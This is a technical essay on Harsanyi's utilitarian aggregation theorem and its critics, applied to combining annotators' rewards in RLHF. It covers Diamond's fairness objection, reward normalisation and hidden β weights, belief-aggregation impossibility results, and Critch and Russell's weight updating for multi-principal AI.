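Greaves also criticises Fleurbaey and Mongin, whose extra welfare functions she considers "just so much uninterpreted mathematics" if no independent quantity exists. The two defences rest on opposite premises, but together they leave Sen's supporters only a narrow position. VNM utility can misrepresent welfare only if welfare has a scale of its own, and a utilitarian can then keep to that scale only by giving up one of Harsanyi's conditions, most plausibly Pareto indifference over lotteries. That position is consistent, but Greaves notes that if "well-being" definitely refers to a scale that differs from VNM utility, Harsanyi's theorems prove weighted utilitarianism false. The theorem holds in either case, and the dispute is only over whether it supports utilitarianism.

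### Diamond's coin toss

Peter Diamond's objection would stand even if VNM utility measured welfare perfectly, because it targets one of the theorem's assumptions. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his case, in which a government has one indivisible good to allocate between two identical people, A and B. It can give the good to A outright or toss a coin for it. If having the good is worth 1 and lacking it is worth 0, giving it to A yields a total of 1 + 0, and the toss yields an expected 0.5 for each person. Both totals are 1, so the two policies tie under an equally weighted sum. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives B a chance.

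Average utility has the same feature when it is used as a language model's goal. It is linear in the policy's probabilities, so if two answers have equal average utility, a policy that alternates between them scores no higher than one that always gives the answer A likes.

The disputed assumption is independence for the group's ranking, which rules out such a preference. In *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1975), Harsanyi insisted that such axioms apply to social decisions, and in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) he argued that rational policymakers must follow them. He thought that people who act for others should meet, if anything, higher standards of rationality than people who act for themselves. Sen replied that this assumes the point in dispute, which is whether independence is a higher standard than a rule that also considers how the good was allocated.

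One of Harsanyi's two more specific arguments is that if a toss is better than giving A the good outright, then after A wins the toss, the same reasoning seems to call for another one, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that A's claim is no longer equal to B's once A has won a fair toss. In their example, there are two people, one indivisible unit of health worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. Society maximises the product of the two expected utilities, so the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Suppose person 1 wins the health. If society now applied the product afresh, it would abandon the plan and give all the money to person 2, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. Epstein and Segal instead update the formula to account for the chance person 2 had of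 winning the health. The updated formula is equivalent to (u₁ + 2)(u₂ + 12). Under it, the original plan scores 14 × 14 = 196 and the revision scores 12 × 15 = 180, so society keeps to the original plan.

Harsanyi also argued that genes and upbringing already distribute advantages at random, and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal agree that a second lottery may add nothing if the natural one was fair. They recommend randomising only when two options are equally good for society, given what has already happened.

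They also show what a theory without social independence could look like. They keep expected utility for individuals and a strong form of the Pareto condition, and replace social independence with two requirements. If society ranks p and q equally, a 70–30 mixture of them must be as good as a 30–70 mixture. And if in such a case somebody prefers p and somebody else prefers q, an even mixture must be better than either. Together with continuity, these conditions force social welfare to be a quadratic function of the individual utilities. One example for two people with non-negative utilities is

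k(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with k at least 0 and less than 1.

With k = 0.5, giving A the good outright scores 0.5 and tossing the coin scores 0.75. At k = 1 the formula would be the square of the sum and rank everything as a utilitarian does. Respect for unanimous preferences is therefore compatible with Diamond's view, but his supporters have to accept that the right decision now can depend on what might have happened earlier but didn't.

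Defenders of independence can instead include fairness in the description of the outcomes. "B goes without after a fair toss" and "B goes without by decree" are then different outcomes. If being passed over without a chance lowers B's utility by 0.1, total utility is 0.9 when A gets the good outright and still 1 with the toss. The sum then favours the toss without violating independence.

This move works only if unfairness makes somebody worse off. If A and B are as well off as before, then under Pareto indifference society cannot count the unfairness at all. Broome accepted that consequence and treated unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. The move also risks making independence empty, because one can explain away any apparent violation by describing the outcomes in enough detail, so defenders need a principle for deciding which differences count. The axioms then also require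 a ranking of some odd lotteries, including one in which "A wins a fair toss" is certain to happen. In RLHF, annotators who compare two finished answers don't see how the model chose between them, so their choices cannot reflect this sort of harm.

If Diamond is right and redescription fails, the theorem remains valid, but it no longer applies to societies that care about fair chances. This is a more serious problem for Harsanyi than Sen's objection because it removes the reason to add utilities of any kind.

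### Preference aggregation as the goal of alignment

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that AI researchers often appeal to Harsanyi's theorem to argue that AI systems should satisfy humanity's aggregate preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that goal, and some of their objections are more fundamental than others.

Annotators' answers may reflect their own welfare, their view of what is best overall, or a criterion the developer gave them. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may fairly measure enjoyment, but it leaves out the legal and moral case against copying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also sometimes give extra weight to the people most affected when judging harm, since most annotators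 may not notice certain forms of discrimination.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider it computationally intractable for a single system to maximise everyone's aggregate preferences, because it would have to infer those preferences and plan for the whole of society. Developers also have little incentive to build an impartial planner, since they answer to investors and governments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect that an attempt to build one would more likely impose the creators' own values.

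Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deepest objection is to the theorem's assumptions. People face choices in which neither option seems better but the two don't seem equal either, as may happen with two very different careers. Such preferences violate completeness, so no single VNM utility function can represent them in the sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that rational agents need not satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that comparing one person's gain with another's always needs a further moral justification.

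Instead of aggregation, they propose a contractualist approach, in which AI systems follow standards that the affected people negotiate, or would agree to under fair conditions. The standards would depend on the system's role, so an assistant and a self-driving car would follow different ones. They think people are more likely to agree on such standards than on one scale for ranking every possible consequence.

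Defenders of aggregation can answer the practical and political objections with a distinction that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves draw, between a procedure for making decisions and the standard for judging the results. Utilitarians can support vetoes, negotiated norms and many separate AI systems if they think these produce more welfare than a central planner would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that a consequentialist might justify contractualist rules this way, though they prefer to base the rules on fair agreement. The objections are a good reason not to treat pooled comparisons as a measure of welfare, but they don't count against the theorem or against welfare as the standard.

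*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* answers the deeper objection by arguing that any other decision procedure must violate at least one of the theorem's reasonable-looking assumptions. That won't persuade critics who already reject completeness and expected utility. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* gives a stronger answer by deriving a Harsanyi-style result without those assumptions. All the expected-utility axioms may fail, and some or even all goods may be incomparable. Comparisons of individual welfare still determine the social ranking, so incomparable goods alone do not rule out utilitarian aggregation.

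That result, however, takes welfare comparisons across people as given, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply and justify them. They also question whether a society with deep disagreements needs an overall ranking of outcomes at all. Harsanyi's theorem cannot settle this, because it assumes that the group has such a ranking.

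## When can annotators' reward functions be put on one scale and added?

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a sum of separate utility functions, but standard RLHF fits a single reward function to all annotators' comparisons. A developer could instead fit one reward function per annotator. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this by learning a common set of features from everyone's data, then estimating how much each annotator cares about each feature.

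Suppose the method works perfectly, with enough comparisons from every annotator, and the annotators have the same beliefs and discount the future in the same way. The developer would still need to know whether the fitted rewards are the kind of utility summed in Harsanyi's theorem, and how a unit of Ann's reward compares with a unit of Bob's.

### Fitted rewards and gambles

Suppose Ann's fitted rewards are 3 for answer t, 2 for z and 0 for o. She then picks t over z 73 times in 100, and z over o 88 times in 100.

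Her VNM utilities depend instead on her choices between lotteries. A developer could measure them with the method in Karni and Weymark's *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024). The developer would offer Ann a choice between z for certain and a gamble that gives t with probability q and o otherwise, and adjust q until she was indifferent. That q is her VNM utility for z, on a scale where t is worth 1 and o is worth 0. Ann's fitted reward for z is 2, which is two thirds of the way from 0 for o to 3 for t, so her fitted rewards are VNM utilities only if q is 2/3. With more answers, the fitted reward for each one has to pass the same test.

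The Bradley–Terry model does not guarantee that fitted rewards agree with VNM utilities. If Ann sees the same answer with and without a spelling mistake, she might pick the clean version 99 times in 100, which produces a reward gap of 4.6, yet refuse even a small risk of a useless answer to get rid of the mistake. Two long answers that take different approaches are harder to compare, so her choices between them may look almost random even if the difference matters a lot to her. Fitted rewards and VNM utilities agree only if her errors depend on nothing except the difference in VNM utility, with the same β for every pair of answers.

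If they disagree, adding the rewards breaks Pareto indifference. Suppose Ann and Bob both have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and both are indifferent between z and an even chance of t or o, so that q is 1/2 instead of 2/3. The summed reward is 4 for z and 3 for the gamble. The developer would then train the model to give z every time instead of giving t or o with equal probability, even though Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the two policies.

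Some annotators may have no stable utility for a reward to measure, but the fitting procedure still returns a reward function for them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "non-attitudes", which show up when people answer the same question differently on different days, from preferences that people construct on the spot and change with the framing.

### β as a hidden weight

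Now suppose the rewards pass the gamble test. Annotator i's fitted reward is then

rᵢ(x) = βᵢuᵢ(x) + cᵢ.

The constant cᵢ doesn't affect the ranking, but βᵢ acts as a weight. If Ann's β is 6 and Bob's is 2, their rewards sum to 6u_A + 2u_B plus a constant, so Ann's utility counts three times as much as Bob's. Suppose Ann's utility is 0.2 higher for answer x than for answer y, and Bob's is 0.4 lower. Then y has the higher total utility, but x has the higher summed reward, because the reward gap is 1.2 for Ann and 0.8 for Bob.

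A developer who knew Ann's and Bob's values of β could divide each person's reward gap by their β, but choices reveal only the product of β and the utility gap. Ann's reward gap of 1.2 fits a β of 6 and a utility gap of 0.2 as well as it fits a β of 2 and a utility gap of 0.6. In the second case, she gains more from x than Bob loses, so x is the better answer. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 1.2 but would not separate it into β and the utility gap.

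Assuming the same β for every annotator does separate β from the scale of the reward, but it also implies that annotators who choose more consistently care more, which is an interpersonal comparison of utility. The assumption is common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives all annotators the same amount of random noise. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) does too, and it measures social welfare as the mean utility in the unit set by that noise. It cites Harsanyi in support, but his theorem doesn't supply such a unit.

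Assumptions about β can change which answer has the higher average utility. Suppose, in a case of the type that Aouad and colleagues use, that 70% of users value an answer at 1 relative to some alternative and the other 30% value it at −10. Average utility is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the alternative is better. In the data, the majority picks the answer 73 times in 100 and the minority almost never does. The data would be exactly the same if the minority valued the answer at −1 and had a β ten times as high, but average utility would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the answer would be better. Aouad and colleagues come close to acknowledging this ambiguity when they describe the most consistent users as those who "care most strongly (or have the most informed opinion)".

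Estimating β instead of assuming it requires another assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets each annotator's "rationality" vary with their background and estimates it jointly with one set of reward parameters. Assuming that everyone shares those parameters rules out differences in strength of feeling, so in this model all differences in consistency come from differences in rationality.

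Numerical ratings have the same problem. *PEBS* (2026) observes that on a scale from 0 to 100, some raters compress their scores, some stretch them and some start from a different baseline, and that pooling the scores mixes up these habits with real differences in reward. Correcting for them is sensible if they are only habits. But the scores alone don't show whether a rater who stays between 40 and 60 is cautious with numbers or doesn't mind much which answer wins.

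### Just-noticeable differences

One argument for adding the fitted rewards unchanged rests on an 1881 proposal by the economist Francis Edgeworth that the smallest difference a person can notice should count equally for everyone. Psychologists usually define a just-noticeable difference as one a person detects 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that happens when βΔu = ln 3, or about 1.1. So 1.1 units of fitted reward is one just-noticeable difference for every annotator, whatever their β, and adding fitted rewards follows Edgeworth's rule. Using a different threshold, such as 90%, changes 1.1 to 2.2 for everyone, so the annotators' relative weights stay the same.

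Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive the rule without using lotteries. They assume that each person strictly prefers one option to another only when the utility gap exceeds a personal threshold δᵢ, and that society has a threshold of its own. Their main axiom, Consistency, covers changes that affect one person only. Society must strictly prefer such a change exactly when that person does. A change that brings Ann just up to her threshold therefore brings society just up to its threshold, and so does a change that brings Bob up to his. Each step has the same social value regardless of who takes it, so society can count steps and add them. The result is a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is proportional to 1/δᵢ. (Strictly, the sum holds only for options that lie whole steps apart.)

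The Consistency axiom suits private goods, but it does not apply to a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, because Ann's answer cannot change while Bob's stays the same. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng relies on a different axiom, which he defends again in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Under his axiom, society should prefer one option to another if at least half the people strictly prefer it and nobody strictly prefers the other. Shared answers can satisfy that condition. Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's axiom lets society take from one person to benefit another as long as the loss is too small to notice, which they compare to deception.

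Giving more weight to people who notice smaller differences is easier to justify in some cases than in others. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park and a healthy one may not, so the rule gives the disabled driver the closer space. But it also gives the better bottle of wine to a connoisseur who can taste the difference rather than to a beginner who can't. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that a model with several periods would give the beginner some good wine now, because a beginner who learns to appreciate it would notice more differences later.

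Annotation looks more like the wine example. An annotator can be consistent because the topic matters to them, but also because they are experienced, well rested or applying a simple rule such as preferring the shorter answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests giving consistent annotators even more influence, by multiplying each annotator's contribution to the training objective by a reliability score built from several consistency checks. This may well make the data a better guide to settled preferences, but it is hard to defend as a way of weighing people's interests, since users who are unsure what they want from a chatbot are still affected by its answers.

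### Equal range, equal sum and equal variance

Another approach is to rescale every annotator's rewards to a common standard before adding them. The usual methods all divide an annotator's rewards by their range, sum or standard deviation. Multiplying someone's utilities by β multiplies each of these by β too, so the division cancels β. It also cancels real differences in strength of feeling, so someone who barely cares about any of the answers gets as much influence as someone with a great deal at stake.

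- **Equal range** sets each person's worst answer to 0 and best answer to 1.
- **Equal sum**, which Sen mentioned in 1970 as an equally symmetrical alternative, sets the worst answer to 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1.
- **Equal variance** gives everyone's utilities the same variance across the available answers.

The choice of rescaling method can change which answer has the highest total. In the table, Ann finds two of the four answers good and two bad, while Bob has one clear favourite. The last three columns add their rescaled rewards, with each person's worst answer set to 0. The equal-variance method scales each person's rewards to a standard deviation of 1.

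| Answer | Ann's reward | Bob's reward | Plain sum | Equal range | Equal sum | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | **1.10** | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| y | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | **0.63** | **2.54** |
| z | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| w | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.27 |

Scaling the annotators' rewards to equal range selects x, while scaling them to equal sum or equal variance selects y. Ann's rewards are all at the ends of her scale, so their variance is large for their range, and equalising the variance shrinks them relative to Bob's.

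*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* evaluates these methods mainly as ways to weigh rival moral theories, but its arguments also apply to people. Equal sum does badly because it can give mirror-image preferences different weights. Suppose Ann thinks one of four answers is terrible and the other three are equally good, while Bob thinks one is wonderful and the other three are equally bad. Equal sum gives each of Ann's good answers 1/3 and Bob's favourite 1, so the gap between Bob's favourite and his other answers counts three times as much as the gap between Ann's good answers and her terrible one.

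Equal range treats the mirror images alike but favours people who sort everything into two categories. The paper's example is a moral theory that classes acts only as permissible or forbidden. Equal range puts every lie at the bottom of that theory's scale, level with the worst catastrophe on a utilitarian theory's scale. An annotator who judges every answer either acceptable or unacceptable would gain influence in the same way.

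The paper tentatively prefers equal variance, arguing that it gives everyone an equal say. A person who is indifferent between all answers has no influence on the total, so one can measure a person's influence by the distance from their list of utilities to the nearest list of identical numbers. With straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation. The argument depends on that measure of distance, which the paper says is not obviously right. Measuring distance by the largest single deviation would support equal range instead.

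Equal range, which economists call relative utilitarianism, has the firmest basis in Harsanyi's framework. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives it from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Karni and Weymark derive it by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. The axiom requires society to be indifferent to a change if Ann gains exactly as much as Bob loses, on their 0-to-1 scales, and everyone else is indifferent. Harsanyi's theorem already gives a weighted sum, so if the gain and the loss are both d, then w_A·d − w_B·d = 0, and the two weights must be equal.

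Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this rests on a moral judgement, because the method treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". Their proof also assumes the condition that makes Harsanyi's weights unique, which cannot hold when annotators outnumber the answers to a prompt. The proof concerns VNM utilities, so a developer who rescales fitted rewards to run from 0 to 1 follows relative utilitarianism only if those rewards pass the gamble test. Aziz writes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that normalised utilities are nonetheless the standard assumption in computational social choice.

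Rescaling also makes the result depend on answers that nobody would choose. Adding a fifth answer to the table, with a reward of −6 for Ann and 0 for Bob, doubles Ann's range from 6 to 12 and shrinks her rescaled gap between x and y from 1 to 0.5. Under equal range, x still scores 1.1, but y now scores 1.5 and wins. This violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the social ranking of x and y to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weaken that axiom because strength of preference can count only if it is inferred from how people rank x and y against other options.

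The choice of answers used for rescaling therefore matters a lot, and current systems often use only the answers to a single prompt. *DARC* (2026) standardises the scores of several reward models within each prompt because the models differ in scale and offset. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, also normalises rewards within each prompt, and that dividing by the standard deviation amounts to changing the temperature. These systems rescale the outputs of models rather than those of individual annotators.

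Rescaling each person's rewards separately for each prompt would treat a question about tone as being as important to Ann as a question about her medication. Her weight would then vary with the prompt, which violates Pareto indifference. It can also produce cycles, with the developer choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A as the options change. Rescaling over all prompts at once avoids both problems, but requires knowing where each answer falls among everything the model might say.

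A developer can avoid choosing a scale by not summing the rewards. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) combines personalised reward models with voting rules that use only each person's ranking of the answers, which is the same for every positive β. A slight preference then counts as much as a strong one. The developer can also use the Nash bargaining rule, which multiplies people's gains over their worst answers. Doubling Ann's β doubles the product for every answer, so the order doesn't change. In the table, x wins under this rule because it is the only answer that is better than the worst for both people. But the product is not a weighted sum, so anyone who uses it to rank lotteries has to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions.

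### Averaging rewards and averaging probabilities

Park and colleagues connect the averaging of rewards to an older way of combining opinions. In this part of their paper, annotators give a probability to each answer instead of picking a winner. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two answers, relates these probabilities to rewards:

Pᵢ(a) = e^(Rᵢ(a)) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is the sum of e^(Rᵢ(b)) over all answers b.

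The geometric mean of the n annotators' probabilities for answer a is the nth root of their product. It equals e raised to the average reward of a, divided by the geometric mean of the Zᵢ. That divisor is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we rescale the results to add up to 1. Averaging the rewards and then applying the Plackett–Luce formula therefore gives the same probabilities as taking the normalised geometric mean of the annotators' probabilities.

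Suppose Ann gives x and y probabilities of 90% and 10%, and Bob gives them 40% and 60%. The geometric means are 0.60 and 0.245, or 71% and 29% after rescaling. The reward gap between x and y is ln 9 = 2.20 for Ann and ln(2/3) = −0.41 for Bob. The average gap is 0.90, and σ(0.90) is also 71%. The ordinary average of the two probabilities for x is 65%.

The theorem in Park and colleagues covers a family of rules with a parameter α. Setting α = 0 gives the plain average, which they identify with utilitarianism. As α falls, the rule gives more weight to the least satisfied annotator, until only that annotator counts. As α rises, the weight shifts towards the most satisfied one. The theorem assumes that all annotators' rewards share a common lower bound. Some such assumption is needed because rewards can be inferred from probabilities only up to an added constant, and when α is not 0, that constant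 affects how much influence an annotator has.

A shared lower bound is not enough, however. Let Ann's rewards for x and y be 0 and 0, and Bob's 0 and ln 3, so that both have a lowest reward of 0. At α = 1, combining their probabilities gives y 62.5%, while combining their rewards gives it 66.7%. The two methods agree in general only if the Zᵢ are equal. A common lower bound does not ensure this, and neither does the common upper bound mentioned in the appendix proof. The result for the plain average is unaffected because the constants cancel there.

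The equivalence leaves the hidden weight in place. The formula contains no β, so each person's β is part of their reward, and more confident annotators have more influence. An annotator who gives x a probability of 99.9% has a reward gap of 6.91 in favour of x, while one who gives y a probability of 60% has a gap of 0.41 in favour of y. Under the plain average, one annotator of the first kind outweighs seventeen of the second. The result is the same whether the first annotator cares deeply, knows the subject well or tends to use extreme numbers.

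It also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that most favours the least satisfied annotator. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 100%. Suppose one annotator believes 60% for x and 40% for y, and everyone else believes 20% and 80%. If everyone reports honestly, x gets 33%. If the lone annotator claims 87% for x, it gets 60%, which matches that annotator's true belief.

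They propose charging annotators according to how their reports affect everyone else, as in certain auctions, so that honest reporting is the best strategy. They show that the resulting rule maximises social welfare, defined here as the negative of a suitable distance between the policy and the annotators' opinions. The policy closest to everyone's stated probabilities does not necessarily have the highest average utility.

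## What happens to the sum when people differ in beliefs or in how they discount the future?

Even if everyone's rewards were on one scale, adding them would assume that people expect the same things to happen. The lotteries in Harsanyi's theorem have known probabilities, so a coin flip between two answers is a 50–50 gamble for Ann, Bob and the group. But the results of a chatbot's advice about a treatment or an investment depend on facts that people may judge differently. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, observe that everybody wants peace and prosperity, but people disagree about how to get them. Disagreement about how much next year matters compared with today can also prevent a fixed weighted sum from representing the group.

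### A gamble that everyone prefers

Suppose a chatbot can give a risky answer or a safe one. The risky answer is worth 1 to Ann and nothing to Bob if some event E occurs, and the reverse if it doesn't. The safe answer is worth 0.6 to each of them. Ann thinks E is 90% likely, and Bob thinks it is 10% likely.

| | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky answer, as each person expects it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
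| Risky answer if E occurs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Risky answer if E does not occur | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the risky answer, but exactly one of them will win. If the group assigns E any single probability p, the expected total is p + (1 − p) = 1, which is less than 1.2. An equal-weight sum therefore ranks the risky answer lower, even though both prefer it. Adding their own expectations gives 1.8 and matches their preference, but no single probability for E produces that total.

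Unequal weights can make the sum match the agreement in this case. If Ann gets a weight of 0.9, Bob gets 0.1, and the group uses Ann's probability for E, the risky answer scores 0.82 and the safe one 0.6. But favoring Ann this heavily causes problems in other choices.

### Why the group has to ignore someone

Economists handle disagreements of this kind with Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected-utility theory. Savage's axioms concern choices whose outcomes depend on uncertain events. A person who satisfies them has a utility function and a set of subjective probabilities, so a group that satisfies them must have its own probability p for E.

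Harsanyi's theorem still applies to gambles with agreed probabilities, so the group's utility is a weighted sum. Now consider a bet that gives Ann 1 if E occurs and does not affect Bob. Ann is indifferent between this bet and a draw from a random-number generator that gives her 1 with an undisputed chance of 90%. Bob is indifferent as well, so by Pareto indifference the group must be too:

a_A · p = a_A · 0.9,

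where a_A is Ann's weight. Either p is 0.9 or Ann's weight is zero. The same argument with a bet that affects only Bob shows that p is 0.1 or Bob's weight is zero. The group must therefore ignore one of them, and the same would be true if their probabilities were 90% and 89%.

Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved general results of this kind. If people's beliefs or utilities are sufficiently independent, Pareto indifference leads to some form of dictatorship, and strong Pareto makes aggregation impossible unless everyone has the same beliefs or the same utilities. In the example, strong Pareto requires both weights to be positive, which leaves no possible value for p. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, had shown that if a procedure combines beliefs and values separately, respects unanimous beliefs and always selects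 a Pareto-optimal option, the group has to adopt one person's beliefs.

The argument above relies on bets that matter to only one person, which are hard to find when all users receive the same answer. Mongin found that solutions without a dictator may exist when people's utilities or beliefs are not independent, which must be the case with a million users and ten answers. But these solutions depend on people's particular preferences, and an equal-weight sum still fails in the example with the risky and safe answers.

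Letting people be unsure of their probabilities helps only in some cases. Suppose Ann considers anything from 60% to 80% plausible for E and Bob considers anything from 70% to 90% plausible. If neither favours any figure within their range, the group can use the overlap, 70% to 80%. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Unless everyone shares at least one most plausible set of probabilities, somebody must get a weight of zero, however close people's views are.

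### Spurious unanimity

Most economists who discuss the impossibility, according to Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, keep the rationality axioms for the group and give up the Pareto principle. He offers a more direct reason for doing so, which he illustrates with a plan to build a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a rich, fast-modernising neighbour. Some of the poor country's inhabitants want the old way of life to disappear and think that the bridge will sweep it away. The rest treasure the old way of life and think that the bridge will bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but their reasons contradict each other. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that it gives an outside organisation no reason to fund the bridge. (It gives no reason to oppose the bridge either.)

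Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a duel between two men. Each man values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. If each is 85% sure he will win, both want the duel. If they agreed on the odds, at most one of them would want to fight.

Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose Ann thinks an event is more likely than not, Bob thinks it is less likely than not, and they rank two outcomes in opposite orders. One gamble yields Ann's favourite if the event occurs and Bob's favourite if it doesn't. Both will prefer this gamble to the reverse one. Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms, any difference in beliefs generates infinitely many such cases, provided the two people rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

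Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply Pareto indifference only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that this weaker condition holds if and only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. The two sets of weights need not match, so a developer could count everyone's utility equally while giving doctors' beliefs more weight on medical questions. With equal weights in the first example, p is 0.5 and the group chooses the safe answer.

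Averaging beliefs has its own problems. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%, from which two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer then asks each person how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, the observer should realise that both drew white and that the total is certainly even, but the average of their answers is still 10%. The example depends on people having private evidence and not sharing it, as is often the case with annotators.

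Another difficulty is that the group's average belief depends on whether it averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose Ann gives E a probability of 90% and Bob gives it 10%, and they then see evidence that is nine times as likely if E is true as if it is false. Averaging first gives 50%, which updates to 90%. Updating first gives 98.8% for Ann and 50% for Bob, which average 74.4%. A normalised geometric mean gives 90% in either order. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that, given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, a group can satisfy expected-utility theory and update correctly only if it combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically.

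### Weights that follow predictions

Another response is to keep the Pareto principle and drop the requirement that the group share one set of beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers an AI system that acts for several principals, who may be people, companies or states. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges by their own beliefs.

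In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

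A robot that waits to see the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. It splits the cake if Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise favours the same person whatever the colour. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to what the robot has observed:

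new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the observations.

Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling.

| Robot's choice | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score after a red cake, with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
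| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 3 |

The weights change by the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule. The proof uses an imaginary weighted coin, flipped before anything happens, to decide whether Alice's or Bob's view of the world is true and whose utility counts. Each observation is then evidence about how the coin landed. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, stresses that the update means something different here, because it changes people's influence and not the robot's opinion about the world. Small differences in belief compound, so if Alice's beliefs give each of 20 observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob's give each 0.5, Alice's weight relative to Bob's grows 38-fold. If they share the same beliefs, the weights stay constant, as in Harsanyi's sum.

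This works better as a contract than as a measure of welfare. Under any shared probability, the bet on the cake yields an expected total of 30, while splitting it yields 40, so the agreement to bet is spuriously unanimous. Someone who predicts badly also loses influence over decisions unrelated to the prediction. Pitis objects that such a bargain is socially suboptimal when the AI system is better informed than its principals, and suggests trying to bring their probabilities together instead. Critch and Russell mainly want to make shared AI systems attractive enough that nations don't race to build separate ones. For that purpose, the parties' expectations when they sign matter most, although the loser must still honour the agreement afterwards.

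The result also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Annotators who work separately have not learned from one another, so some of their disagreements might disappear if they talked.

### Different discount factors

In the cake example, the weights change because of what the robot observes. Pitis shows that they must also change with time alone if people discount the future at different rates. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a benefit one step later counts for 90% as much as the same benefit now. Let Ann's factor be 0.9 and Bob's be 0.5, with starting weights of 1 each. The value of a plan to each person is

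V = reward now + discount factor × value of the rest of the plan,

so the sum of their values is

(Ann's reward now + Bob's reward now) + 0.9 × (the rest for Ann) + 0.5 × (the rest for Bob).

The plan that looks best today therefore gives Ann a weight of 0.9 and Bob a weight of 0.5 from the next step on. The group will stick to this plan only if tomorrow's ranking uses those weights. Ann's relative influence grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at each step and is about 19 times its starting level after five steps.

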